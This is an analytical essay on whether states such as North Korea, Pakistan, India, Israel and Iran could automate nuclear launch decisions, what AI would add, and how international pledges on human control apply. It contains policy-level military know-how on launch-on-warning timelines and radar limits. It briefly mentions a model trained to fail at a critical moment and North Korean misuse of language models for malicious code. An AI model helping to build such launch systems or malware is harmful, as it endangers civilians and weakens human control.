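Launch on warning depends on a missile's flight time, which depends mostly on distance. A missile launched at 45 degrees needs the least speed to cover a distance R. If we ignore air resistance, the curve of the Earth and the time the engine burns, its flight takes √(2R/g), where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. A 500-kilometre flight therefore takes about 320 seconds. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) made a fuller calculation for India and Pakistan in *Early Warning in South Asia* and found flight times as short as 300 seconds.

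Detection takes some of that time. According to Scientific American, a radar that India imported from Israel could detect a missile and determine its course within 110 seconds of launch. The table subtracts those 110 seconds from several flight times. The figures for the Shaheen and the Pralay come from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the Korean figure comes from the formula.

| Flight | Time | Left after 110 seconds |
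|---|---|---|
| Pakistani Shaheen missile to New Delhi | About 7 minutes | About 5 minutes |
| Indian Pralay missile to Islamabad | Under 6 minutes | About 4 minutes at most |
| Shortest ballistic flight between India and Pakistan | 5 minutes | 3 minutes 10 seconds |
| 300 kilometres across the Korean peninsula | About 4 minutes | A little over 2 minutes |

In the time left, officers would have to confirm the warning, find the leader, get a decision, send the order and launch. Scientific American reports that American specialists once took eight minutes to establish that a warning of a Soviet launch was false, longer than any missile flight in the table. The Nuclear Threat Initiative thinks it extremely unlikely that a warning would reach either prime minister before the missile did. That may underrate the radar, but officers would still have to believe its warning and reach the prime minister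 by telephone.

Mian and colleagues concluded in 2003 that the warning would at best leave enough time to confirm that the signals were genuine, with no time to deliberate. Any response would have to be "predetermined and automatic", and if that response were a launch, they saw a significant likelihood of accidental nuclear war. The pressure to automate in South Asia therefore comes from geography and predates any language model.

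Pakistan has no warning satellites, and buying some would give it little extra warning. An American or Russian satellite gives several minutes more warning than a radar, because a radar can't detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon. India and Pakistan are so close that a radar would detect a missile early, while an infrared satellite couldn't detect it until it had climbed above any cloud, which takes about a minute. Mian and colleagues found that radars and satellites would give roughly equal warning there.

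Cruise missiles are worse for the defender. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* estimates that India's BrahMos, which travels at about three times the speed of sound, would take two to five minutes to reach Pakistani territory from northern or central India. South Asian Voices' *Launching an Expanded Missile Flight Test Notification Regime* adds that cruise missiles are harder to track than ballistic ones, both on the ground and in flight.

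Part of the difficulty is that the horizon hides low-flying missiles. A radar h₁ metres above the ground can detect a missile flying at h₂ metres only within about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres. With the radar on a 20-metre mast and the missile at 15 metres, that is 34 kilometres, which a BrahMos covers in about half a minute. Better software might recognise the missile a few seconds sooner, but it can't detect a missile that is still below the horizon. An aircraft would help far more, because the same radar at 9,000 metres would have a horizon of about 400 kilometres.

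A launch-on-warning system could also start a war even if its sensors were perfect. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead, and Pakistan did not retaliate. A launch-on-warning system would have correctly reported an incoming Indian missile, but even better sensors could not have shown that the launch was a mistake.

### North Korea

North Korea has no known satellite that detects missile launches. It put a reconnaissance satellite into orbit in November 2023, but a single satellite of that kind passes over any one base only briefly. In March 2025 state media showed Kim Jong Un inspecting new surveillance equipment, including what appeared to be the country's first airborne early-warning aircraft. Experts told The Washington Times (2025) that such equipment could stabilise the peninsula more than destabilise it, presumably because a leader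 who can see that no attack is coming has less reason to fire. But one aircraft can't stay in the air all the time, and an attacker would want to destroy it first. Too little is public about North Korea's ground radars to tell whether they could track a ballistic missile.

Aiming is a smaller problem, because planners can choose the coordinates of cities and air bases years ahead. Automatic retaliation against these targets therefore doesn't need the targeting network that precision strikes require. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026) judges that North Korea probably lacks such a network, and notes that North Korean missiles performed poorly in Ukraine until Russian engineers improved them.

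North Korea has many missile launchers but fewer nuclear warheads. 38 North's *North Korea Tests New Theater Launch Platforms* (2026) reports that Kim received 50 new road-mobile launchers in February for the KN-25, a short-range missile that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The EurAsian Times (2026) puts the number of nuclear warheads at 60, ten more than a year earlier. Most of the launchers would therefore carry conventionally armed missiles, and an automatic order for all of them to fire would start a large conventional bombardment along with any nuclear strike.

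If North Korea keeps its warheads apart from its missiles, as Smith and Bernstein expect, an enemy could stop a launch by attacking the storage sites or the roads between them. Moving and assembling the weapons would involve several organisations, which would give South Korea its earliest and clearest sign of an attack. If Kim wanted a machine to fire for him after a surprise strike, he would have to keep at least a few weapons assembled in peacetime, and a general could gain access to them.

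His fears would also affect which machine he wanted. If he mainly feared losing his weapons, he would need launch on warning, and North Korea has neither the sensors nor the warning time for it. If he expected any nuclear use to end his regime, he would want to wait as long as possible, as Smith and Bernstein point out. He could then use a lost-contact switch or an explosion trigger, which are both much easier to build. Either would still need command links that survive an attack, and there is almost no public information about which of North Korea's links would survive.

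North Korea's government talks a great deal about AI. Khang Vu (2026), in *North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI*, reports that this year's party congress for the first time stressed putting AI into every branch of the armed forces, including the Strategic Force, which operates the long-range missiles. Kim claimed that the 50 new launchers use AI and a "compound targeting" system, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, February 25, 2026*. That could describe a trained guidance system or an ordinary fire-control program that follows fixed rules. Bruce Bennett, an American defence analyst quoted in The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes*, says of similar claims about drones that it is unclear how much of the flying was done by people.

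The published research is more modest. 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) describes a 2022 North Korean study that trained a program to fight a simulated battle by trial and error. The program earned rewards for winning, hitting the enemy with a larger share of its shells, and surviving longer. The simulation appears to be a small artillery battle, with no obvious connection to nuclear launch. An older project, which used AI to monitor vibrations in hydroelectric turbines, is closer to what an explosion trigger would need, because both must distinguish abnormal vibrations from normal ones.

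North Korea's best-documented use of language models is in crime. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes hackers who use them to write and debug malicious code, and IT workers who hide their nationality and feed live subtitles from job interviews into a model to get answers. About 20 companies showed interest in one such worker on a single day, all for AI work. South Korean intelligence experts say in NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* that the country seemed in 2024 to be exploring its own generative model.

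38 North also expects North Korea to experiment with "AI-based command structures for strategic forces", but the article offers no evidence that such a structure exists. It describes some of the known military work, such as autonomous systems and attack drones, as being at an early stage. It also says North Korea prefers to adapt what others have made, often with minimal changes. Any military model North Korea fields is therefore likely to be a foreign one with some extra training.

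Vu thinks hardware and electricity will hold North Korea back. Export controls keep it from buying enough graphics processors for large-scale training, despite some smuggling, and in 2024 it generated only 4.2 per cent as much electricity as South Korea. These are good reasons to doubt that North Korea could build a frontier model, but weak reasons to doubt that it could build the designs compared here. South Korea generates roughly 600 terawatt-hours a year, so North Korea's output averages nearly 3 gigawatts, while a server that runs a capable downloaded model draws around 10 kilowatts. Vu also worries that an enemy would bomb the data centres that AI-enabled weapons rely on, but a small classifier can run in a bunker once it has been trained.

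His argument about data is stronger. North Korea can learn from Russia's war in Ukraine if Russia shares the records, but that is largely a land war, so its air force, navy and nuclear forces would have to train their software on simulations.

Vu's most alarming scenario is a missile force whose AI identifies targets and retaliates by itself after losing contact with the leadership. He fears it could mistake a temporary loss of communication for a decapitation strike. That danger is real, but it comes from using lost contact as the trigger, a condition a timer can detect without AI. AI would add only the ability to choose targets, which a state planning to hit fixed targets doesn't need. He also treats field commanders' existing authority to launch as settled, but neither North Korea's nuclear law nor its constitution goes that far.

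### Pakistan, with India and Israel for comparison

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* that Pakistan has about 170 warheads. They quote Samar Mubarik Mund, a former head of the country's missile development complex, who said in 2013 that each warhead was "stored in three to four different parts at three to four different locations". The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Pakistan's Nuclear Arsenal is Becoming More Vulnerable* also describes separate storage, and argues that the system guarding the weapons now faces more pressure with less help from abroad.

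An automatic order can't launch a weapon whose parts are kept in four places, least of all within five minutes. But Mund's statement is 13 years old, and in 2024 Khalid Kidwai, an adviser to Pakistan's nuclear command, spoke of an "operationally ready nuclear capability". He may have meant only that crews could assemble the weapons quickly. Pakistan has also acquired short-range nuclear missiles to counter an Indian invasion, and these would be of little use if their warheads arrived too late.

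Pakistan has institutions that could carry on after a leader's death. Kristensen and colleagues describe a National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister and made up of civilians and officers, and a Strategic Plans Division that handles everything from storage to operational planning. A 2025 constitutional amendment added a Commander of the National Strategic Command, who oversees the nuclear forces and reports through the army, according to EUAA's *Pakistan Army*. StratNews Global reports that the body under the prime minister keeps the final say on nuclear use, but also mentions talk that this body's role will be merely informational.

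Pakistan has less reason than North Korea to want an automated nuclear system. Kim might prefer one because he distrusts his generals. In Pakistan, the generals already run much of the nuclear command, and if an attack killed one of them, another could take over.

The strongest pressure on Pakistan comes from India. In May 2025, Indian conventional missiles struck several Pakistani bases. Kristensen and colleagues list repair contracts that show damage at the Sargodha complex, in and around the Kirana Hills, where tunnels may hold missiles or weapons. Local videos suggested at least one explosion in the hills themselves. India denied targeting the hills, and the explosion may have been unintentional. If Pakistan had wired shock sensors in those tunnels to a launch system, the system might have classified a stray missile strike as an attack on the nuclear arsenal.

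Pakistan seems to be putting its effort into conventional forces instead. *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) interprets the new Army Rocket Force Command and higher defence spending as a shift in that direction. Conventional missiles would let Pakistan respond to Indian strikes without a nuclear decision, which would reduce the need to make one quickly.

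Pakistan's air force uses Swedish-built radar aircraft for warning, but they are better suited to tracking planes and cruise missiles than to watching for ballistic missile launches around the clock. Pakistan has no known satellite that detects launches, and very little is public about its military AI.

India has more of what launch on warning requires, including the Israeli radar. Borja and Ramana study India's nuclear command by looking at its military command centres, satellites and missiles, and they treat advances in military communications as a clue to its nuclear communications. India also has less reason to hurry. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) explains that India is conventionally stronger than most of its neighbours, except China, which has allowed it a more relaxed nuclear posture with more political control. It adds that some Indian officials and strategists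 have recently hinted at pre-emptive strikes on Pakistan, and that this affects how Pakistan's command system works.

Israel, with about 90 warheads, could train a machine-learning classifier on real missile attacks, which hardly any other state could do. Its radars have tracked hundreds of Iranian ballistic missiles since April 2024. All of those missiles carried conventional warheads, so training on this data would not enable the software to recognise a nuclear one. Israel's skill at finding targets with AI does not show that it uses AI in its nuclear command, about which it says almost nothing.

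### Iran without a known weapon

Iran has no known nuclear weapon, but outsiders know much less about its uranium than they did before the bombing of June 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, reported on 13 November 2026 that it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. It also could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

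That uranium was enriched to 60 per cent, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* gives 90 per cent as the level for a bomb. Enriching all 440.9 kilograms to that level without losses would yield about 294 kilograms. Kristensen and colleagues assume 15 to 18 kilograms for a first-generation warhead, so Iran's stock could supply at most 16 to 19 warheads. Iran would need a working plant to enrich the uranium further. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA has never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared last year, and that the 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants.

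Iran has moved politically towards building a bomb but has not decided to build one. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that Iranian members of parliament have debated a change of nuclear doctrine. Parliament already has bills before it to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iran has promised not to build nuclear weapons. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the head of parliament's national security committee says parliament will pass one quickly if the leadership decides to leave.

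Until Iran has a nuclear weapon, it cannot use any of the designs that launch one, whatever software it has. If it built its first few warheads in secret, it would probably hide them in parts, because a complete missile is easier to find, and an automatic order could not launch a warhead stored that way. Automation would become possible only once Iran had enough warheads to keep some ready, and by then its leaders would have had to decide which officers could use them.

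### What frontier models would add

These states can already get capable models, so access is not the main obstacle. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A government can copy an open-weight model onto a network with no internet connection, and the developer cannot take it back.

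Coding help is the easiest benefit to use. A model could write the control program for a lost-contact switch in minutes, but a competent engineer could write it in days, and Vu does not think North Korea lacks skilled people. The help would matter more for launch on warning, where programmers have to join radars from different countries and decades into one network. A model could also write test cases that the engineers had not thought of. Because a bug could start a war, someone would still have to check the model's code very carefully.

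Better sensor analysis is probably worth more, though it adds little range. A radar's echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so software that let a radar recognise echoes half as strong would increase its range by only 19 per cent (a factor of 2^(1/4)). For a radar with a range of 500 kilometres, that adds 95 kilometres, which a missile with the same range covers in about a minute. The extra range doesn't help if the launch site is already within range, as it often would be in Korea or along the border between India and Pakistan.

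The larger gain would come from fewer false alarms. An officer with three minutes and a radar that often mistakes birds for missiles will spend all three minutes checking alarms. If a classifier filtered out most of the birds, the officer could check the remaining alarms properly. A small specialised classifier does this better than a language model, and engineers knew how to build one long before 2022. 38 North's 2024 study describes transfer learning, in which engineers adapt somebody else's trained model with far fewer examples than they would need to train one from scratch. It also warns that North Korean researchers could rent computing power from foreign cloud services, which would weaken export controls on hardware. Frontier models might help with programming and image labelling.

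Synthetic training data would probably help the least, although it seems the most promising. A frontier model can help write a simulator that produces a million artificial attacks overnight. The simulator can model missile paths well, since a ballistic missile's path follows from its speed and angle. But nobody in Pyongyang knows exactly how the newest American missiles look on North Korean radar, or which decoys would come with them. The classifier would learn the programmers' guesses and give high-confidence results based on them. Artificial attacks also can't shorten the 30 years of clean operation, because the doubt is about how the system behaves with real birds, weather and equipment faults.

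An AI model can't put a radar on a mountain, keep an aircraft in the air or assemble a warhead. It may even add a worry, because a North Korean officer who depends on an American or Chinese model has to consider whether somebody trained it to fail at a critical moment, and he can't find out by reading its parameters.

### Grades

The grades in the table are judgements, from thin evidence, of what each state could field within about five years. "Within reach" means the state could probably do so without other governments noticing. "Visible effort" means it could do so only with tests, new sensors or changes in warhead handling that others would probably see. "Not credible soon" means no careful commander would have good reason to rely on the result. The word in brackets shows the confidence in each grade. The grades in the first four rows are for systems in which the machine triggers the launch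 itself.

| Design | North Korea | Pakistan | India | Israel | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost-contact switch | Within reach (medium) | Visible effort (low) | Visible effort (low) | Within reach (low) | Not credible soon (medium) |
| Explosion trigger | Visible effort (medium) | Visible effort (medium) | Visible effort (medium) | Visible effort (low) | Not credible soon (high) |
| Launch on warning | Not credible soon (high) | Not credible soon (medium) | Visible effort (low) | Visible effort (low) | Not credible soon (high) |
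| Trained classifier of attack data | Not credible soon (high) | Not credible soon (medium) | Not credible soon (low) | Within reach (low) | Not credible soon (high) |
| Language-model adviser | Within reach (high) | Within reach (high) | Within reach (high) | Within reach (high) | Within reach (high) |

Without frontier models, only the last row of the table would be different. North Korea could already have built a lost-contact switch in 1990, although it had no warhead to connect it to. Frontier models may make some of the other designs cheaper or a little more accurate, but not by enough to change their grades.

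North Korea's grade for the lost-contact switch depends on its being able to hide a few assembled weapons. If Kim insists on storing every warhead apart from its missile, the grade falls to "visible effort", because crews would have to put the parts together before the switch was any use. Iran's grades, by contrast, may be too low. Inspectors lost track of the uranium more than a year ago, so a secret weapon is possible, though a secret arsenal with sensors and tested links is much less likely.

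Pakistan's grade for the same switch could change soonest, because of its submarines. It commissioned its first Hangor-class submarine in April 2026 and has developed a sea-launched cruise missile. If Pakistan sends nuclear missiles out on patrol, their warheads will have to be on board and at least nearly complete. Captains will also need orders for what to do if they lose contact with headquarters, and with those orders in place, Pakistan would have little need for the switch.

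## What calling it all "AI" does to threats and agreements

A government can benefit from a launch machine it hasn't built, as long as its enemies believe the machine may exist, as with North Korea's "automatic" strike clause. Calling the machine "AI" might make the threat more frightening and might also determine whether an international agreement applied to it, even if the government gained no new ability to launch missiles.

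### A threat that a computer would carry out

A nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out invites devastating retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can't swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that a launch computer could commit a leader to a threat in the same way, since the prospect of national suicide would not deter a computer unless somebody programmed it to.

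They tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read a story set in 2030, in which Russia under Vladimir Putin invades Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In the ordinary version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the automated version, he has announced that "Russia's artificial intelligence systems would automatically launch a nuclear weapon" if Russian warning systems detected such a move, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is on.

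Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. They also said how strongly they would support or oppose Britain crossing it.

The first experiment, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public, about half of whom read each version of the threat. Those who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher on average. Of that group, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the ordinary threat. Respondents also rated an accidental launch about 13 points more likely under automation.

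A second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, used milder wording that left out the sentences saying whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was too small to distinguish from chance.

The third experiment, in October 2024, involved 117 members of parliament (MPs). Each read a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons, and then both nuclear threats in random order. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the MPs' average answers.

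| MPs' average answer | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs did not find the automated threat measurably more believable than the ordinary one, as the gap of about half a point is well within chance. But they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat, a net change of 10 or 11 people in a group of 117.

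Automation's share of the effect depends on the measure. On the seven-point scale, making the threat openly nuclear raised opposition by 0.39 points, and automating it added only 0.18. But the share of MPs who supported crossing the line fell by 13.3 percentage points between the vague warning and the automated threat, and automation accounts for about nine of those. This difference suggests that a few MPs near the middle of the scale moved just far enough to change sides. If the scale runs from 1 for strong support to 7 for strong opposition, the average MP still leaned towards defending Estonia.

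### What the word "AI" contributed

The experiments can't show whether the word "AI" made any difference. The automated version moved the decision from Putin to a machine, called the machine AI, and added a public announcement, so any of these changes could have produced the effect. Schwartz and Horowitz describe no other substantive change to the wording in the later experiments, so the reference to AI presumably stayed in.

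The machine in the story does nothing that requires AI. It launches if a sensor detects strike aircraft, a fixed rule that engineers could have written in the 1980s. A third group could have read the same threat with "a simple computer program" in place of "artificial intelligence systems", which would have shown the effect of the label. A fourth could have read that Putin had ordered missile crews to fire without asking him again, which would have shown whether the threat works without a machine.

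Schwartz and Horowitz's theory does not depend on AI, and their paper mentions both hard-coded systems like the Soviet Perimeter and trained ones. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) are less careful in the subtitle of *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, their article about the results for a wider audience, where they credit artificial intelligence with making nuclear threats more effective. The data support only the narrower claim that some people were moved a little more by a threat when told an AI would carry it out than when it was left to Putin.

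Under one of their explanations for the MPs' answers, the label would matter. An MP who wants to back down may find it easier to defend the choice to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine than to a familiar dictator. "Artificial intelligence" sounds more unprecedented than "timer", so it might provide a better excuse. Their other explanation, that nobody can bargain with a computer, applies equally to a timer.

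The results also come from conditions that differ from those facing North Korea or Pakistan. In the scenario, a major power uses a nuclear threat to protect a conquest, while a weaker state would more likely use one to deter an attack on its leaders or weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that some leaders without secure forces might see automation as a way to deter a first strike, but they leave this for later research. The MPs also answered a questionnaire without the pressure of a real crisis, in which a leader might have six minutes to decide while a general waits on the telephone.

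The most important limit is that a target may not believe the machine exists. The story told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, but a real government would rarely have such confirmation. If a target thinks there is a probability q that the machine exists, and that it makes nuclear use 12.3 points more likely than a human leader would, the threat gains q × 12.3 points. If q is one in four, that is about three points, which would be hard to notice in a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz think doubt might weaken the threat less than this, because an uncertain risk of nuclear war may frighten people more than its average size suggests.

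A state that wants its machine to be believed in has trouble proving that the machine exists. Showing others the source code would reveal weaknesses, and a state that gains from the threat has a reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that recent progress in frontier AI makes a claim to have such a machine technically plausible. They also expect people to believe the claim more readily when it comes from an autocrat known to distrust his military, which fits Smith and Bernstein's description of Kim.

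The technical part of the claim has been plausible since the Soviet Union tested Perimeter in 1984, but specialists doubt that a leader would give up control, and a better language model doesn't make a leader more likely to do so. If frontier AI helps a bluff, it probably helps with politicians and voters who have never heard of Perimeter but use chatbots.

### What governments have promised

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, and whether a promise mentions AI affects what it restricts. Three cases help to compare these promises: a dead hand that fires with no officer involved, a threshold detector that warns a leader of an attack, and a standing order for officers to fire if they lose contact with headquarters.

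The broadest promise dates from 2022 and does not mention AI. In a joint working paper, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes this text and several later ones. The word "executing" rules out the dead hand. It may also rule out the version of Perimeter with officers in a bunker, because the missiles launch without their crews. "Informing" covers the detector, so a person would have to take some part in the warning, as Petrov did in 1983. The promise allows the standing order, since human officers would do the firing.

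A 2023 American draft declaration on military AI contained the same promise, but the published version omits it. Kimball regards the omission as a step back. American diplomacy on the declaration has since stalled.

According to the official accounts that Kimball quotes, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The sentence recording this does not mention AI, but a separate one calls for prudence in developing military AI. Writers often merge the two sentences and describe the statement as an agreement about AI. New Paradigms Forum presents it as a response to the fear of "killer robots" in nuclear war, while Schwartz and Horowitz describe it as an informal agreement not to automate nuclear decisions.

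The difference matters because a government with a simple timer could say that an agreement about AI does not apply to the timer. It could not say this about the original sentence. But that sentence covers only "the decision" and not the warning or the execution, so a leader who switched on a dead hand in a crisis could claim that they made the decision at that moment and that the machine was only carrying it out.

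The American defence act for 2025 is narrower still. Under section 1638, the use of AI must not weaken the principle that carrying out the president's decisions takes "positive human actions". This would cover a system like the American dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, but only if it used AI. A version built from fixed rules would fall outside the provision, although general American policy would still forbid it.

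That policy has also become a little looser on paper. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. In its report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it promised to keep one "for informing and executing" them. Without "all actions critical to", a single person somewhere in the process might be enough. The change may only be an abbreviation, but how much of the informing a person must still do matters because the head of Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission.

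Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in January 2026 that Russia had made no pledge like those of the other large nuclear powers. In May, Russia reported to the same conference that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". It did not name AI, referring only to "technological progress". Russia can make this statement without dismantling Perimeter, provided that Yarynich and Hoffman are right about the officers in the bunker.

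### The General Assembly's resolution

The text with the widest scope is the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution's title refers only to AI, but in the first paragraph the Assembly demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The demand therefore also covers rule-based systems such as Perimeter, a timer or a threshold detector.

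The second paragraph, which contains the practical request, is narrower. The Assembly urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that command systems "that integrate artificial intelligence" will stay under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to tell other states, voluntarily, how they put this into practice. A government that built a lost-contact switch from a clock and a radio would have nothing to publish under this paragraph, even though the switch would defy the first.

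| Text | Dead hand without officers | Threshold detector | Standing order to officers | Names AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Ruled out | A person must take part | Allowed | No |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Probably ruled out | Not covered | Allowed | Not in the nuclear sentence |
| US defence act for 2025 | Covered only if it uses AI | Not covered | Allowed | Yes |
| UN resolution, paragraph 1 | Ruled out | Needs human oversight | Allowed | Yes, as one case among others |
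| UN resolution, paragraph 2 | Covered only if it uses AI | Covered only if it uses AI | Not covered | Yes |
| Russian report, 2026 | Probably ruled out | Not mentioned | Allowed | No |

None of these texts restricts standing orders, which are the most likely meaning of North Korea's "automatic" clause. This gap comes from the term "human control", not from the label "AI". "Human control" specifies who acts but not when the decision is made, so a captain who opens a sealed envelope and fires meets the texts' requirement. Deleting "AI" from all of them would extend the rules to timers and detectors, but still not to pre-delegation.

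The weaker nuclear states have accepted very little of this. North Korea and Israel voted against the UN resolution. According to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, Pakistan, India and China abstained, and every nuclear-armed state either opposed the text or abstained. Iran was not among the nine opponents. Jensen and colleagues credit Pakistan, but not North Korea, with a commitment to human control. Pakistan's abstention doesn't cancel that commitment.

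North Korea's vote probably had little to do with the details of nuclear command. On the same day it also opposed a resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 167 votes to 5, and another on autonomous weapons. Of the three resolutions, Britain and France opposed only the nuclear one, although its preamble refers approvingly to their 2022 promise. They presumably objected to something specific to nuclear weapons, such as the request for public information about command systems or the opening statement that only abolition guarantees safety.

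The United States voted against all three. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the U.S. delegation feared the broader resolution on military AI would lead to "a global governance regime" for the technology. The AI label hurt the effort to secure human control of nuclear weapons. The United States promises such control in its own documents but voted against a resolution calling for it, and the association sees that vote as consistent with American resistance to any international control of AI. The same demand in a resolution about nuclear accidents might still have failed, but not because of opposition to AI governance.

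*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, an Indian analysis from the Observer Research Foundation, puts more weight on rivalry between the nuclear powers and on the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. Both problems would exist without the debate over AI.

Little had changed by November 2026. Kimball reported that the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. The resolution put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda for its 2026 session. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that they saw "modest progress" towards agreement on human control. In November, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still called for agreements that would turn the broad principle into working safeguards.

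### A promise nobody can check

One objection to a stronger agreement is that nobody can verify a limit on software. Schwartz and Horowitz support a ban on automated launch but concede that compliance would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of one another's weapons.

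Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite images, but the images don't show what a launch computer would do. If a state let inspectors read its code, they would still have to confirm that the computers in the bunker ran only that code. Engineers could install a different version the day after the inspectors left. It may differ by only one connection, as the two versions of Perimeter would.

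This objection applies at least as strongly to old machines as to new ones. A frontier language model needs a server, electricity and people who know how to run it, all of which leave some trace. A lost-contact switch needs a cheap chip, and a standing order needs only a piece of paper. If rules should cover what inspectors can find, the simple systems that weaker states are most likely to use would be the last ones covered.

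Schwartz and Horowitz reply that an unverifiable promise can still discourage cheating, because a government that signed a treaty and was then caught with an automatic system would lose more than one that had promised nothing. They also suggest that signatories write the ban into domestic law and that states threaten sanctions in advance against anyone found to have an automatic system. These measures might work on Pakistan, which has aid and trade to lose. They are much weaker against North Korea, which is already under heavy sanctions and whose domestic law calls for an automatic strike.

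Another reply is to regulate the connection between systems instead of the software. The Arms Control Association proposed in 2024 that states keep their early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise a launch, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. This rule would apply to any kind of program that produces the warning. The delay would be small even in South Asia. If the transfer took 20 seconds, an officer with a little over three minutes would lose about a tenth of that time. The association also wants American modernisation to preserve the layers of human oversight in the old command systems and leave out unnecessary new software of any kind.

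A hidden cable would be almost as hard for inspectors to detect as a hidden line of code, so the separation is more useful as a safety measure that a state adopts for its own benefit. After India's accidental missile launch of 2022, Pakistan has good reason to want this separation, whether or not India can verify it.

A treaty could also cover the weapons themselves by requiring states to store warheads apart from missiles. Software could not then launch a nuclear strike by itself, because people would first have to fit the warheads. A state that agreed to this and let others monitor the storage sites would give more assurance against automatic launch than one that published all its source code. Pakistan reportedly stored its warheads this way for years, though its short-range missiles and new submarines make that harder to continue. North Korea would be very reluctant to allow monitoring,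 because an enemy could use the information to destroy its weapons.

Kimball proposes that military officials report regularly on the AI tools in their nuclear operations and that independent auditors check that they follow good practice. Auditors could do this without reading any code, by interviewing officers, watching an exercise and asking what happens when the screen doesn't match the sensor data. This is a sensible way to examine procedures, which did more than software to prolong the false alarm of June 1980. But as Kimball frames it, officials would report only on AI-assisted tools, so their reports would not have covered the faulty message generator of 1980.

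Outsiders can easily verify whether a state has made a public threat. Schwartz and Horowitz's results concern a leader who announces that a computer will launch, and the announcement has to be public, or at least reach the target, to have any effect. An agreement could therefore forbid states to claim that their weapons will fire automatically, and any government could detect a violation in another's speeches or laws. The ban would not stop a state from building a secret dead hand, but it would remove some of the benefit of bluffing. North Korea's 2022 law would already violate it.

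### Useful attention or misplaced attention

People who welcome the AI label can point out that it has revived interest in an old danger. Lin reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that his February 2025 search found several hundred works published since 2022 that mentioned both subjects. Some of that interest has reached the older systems. In evidence to a UK Parliament inquiry into AI in weapons, one witness also argues against dead hands and warns that pre-delegation makes accidental nuclear use more likely. The first paragraph of the UN resolution is a better example, because 118 states voted for human control of every nuclear command system in a debate that AI had started.

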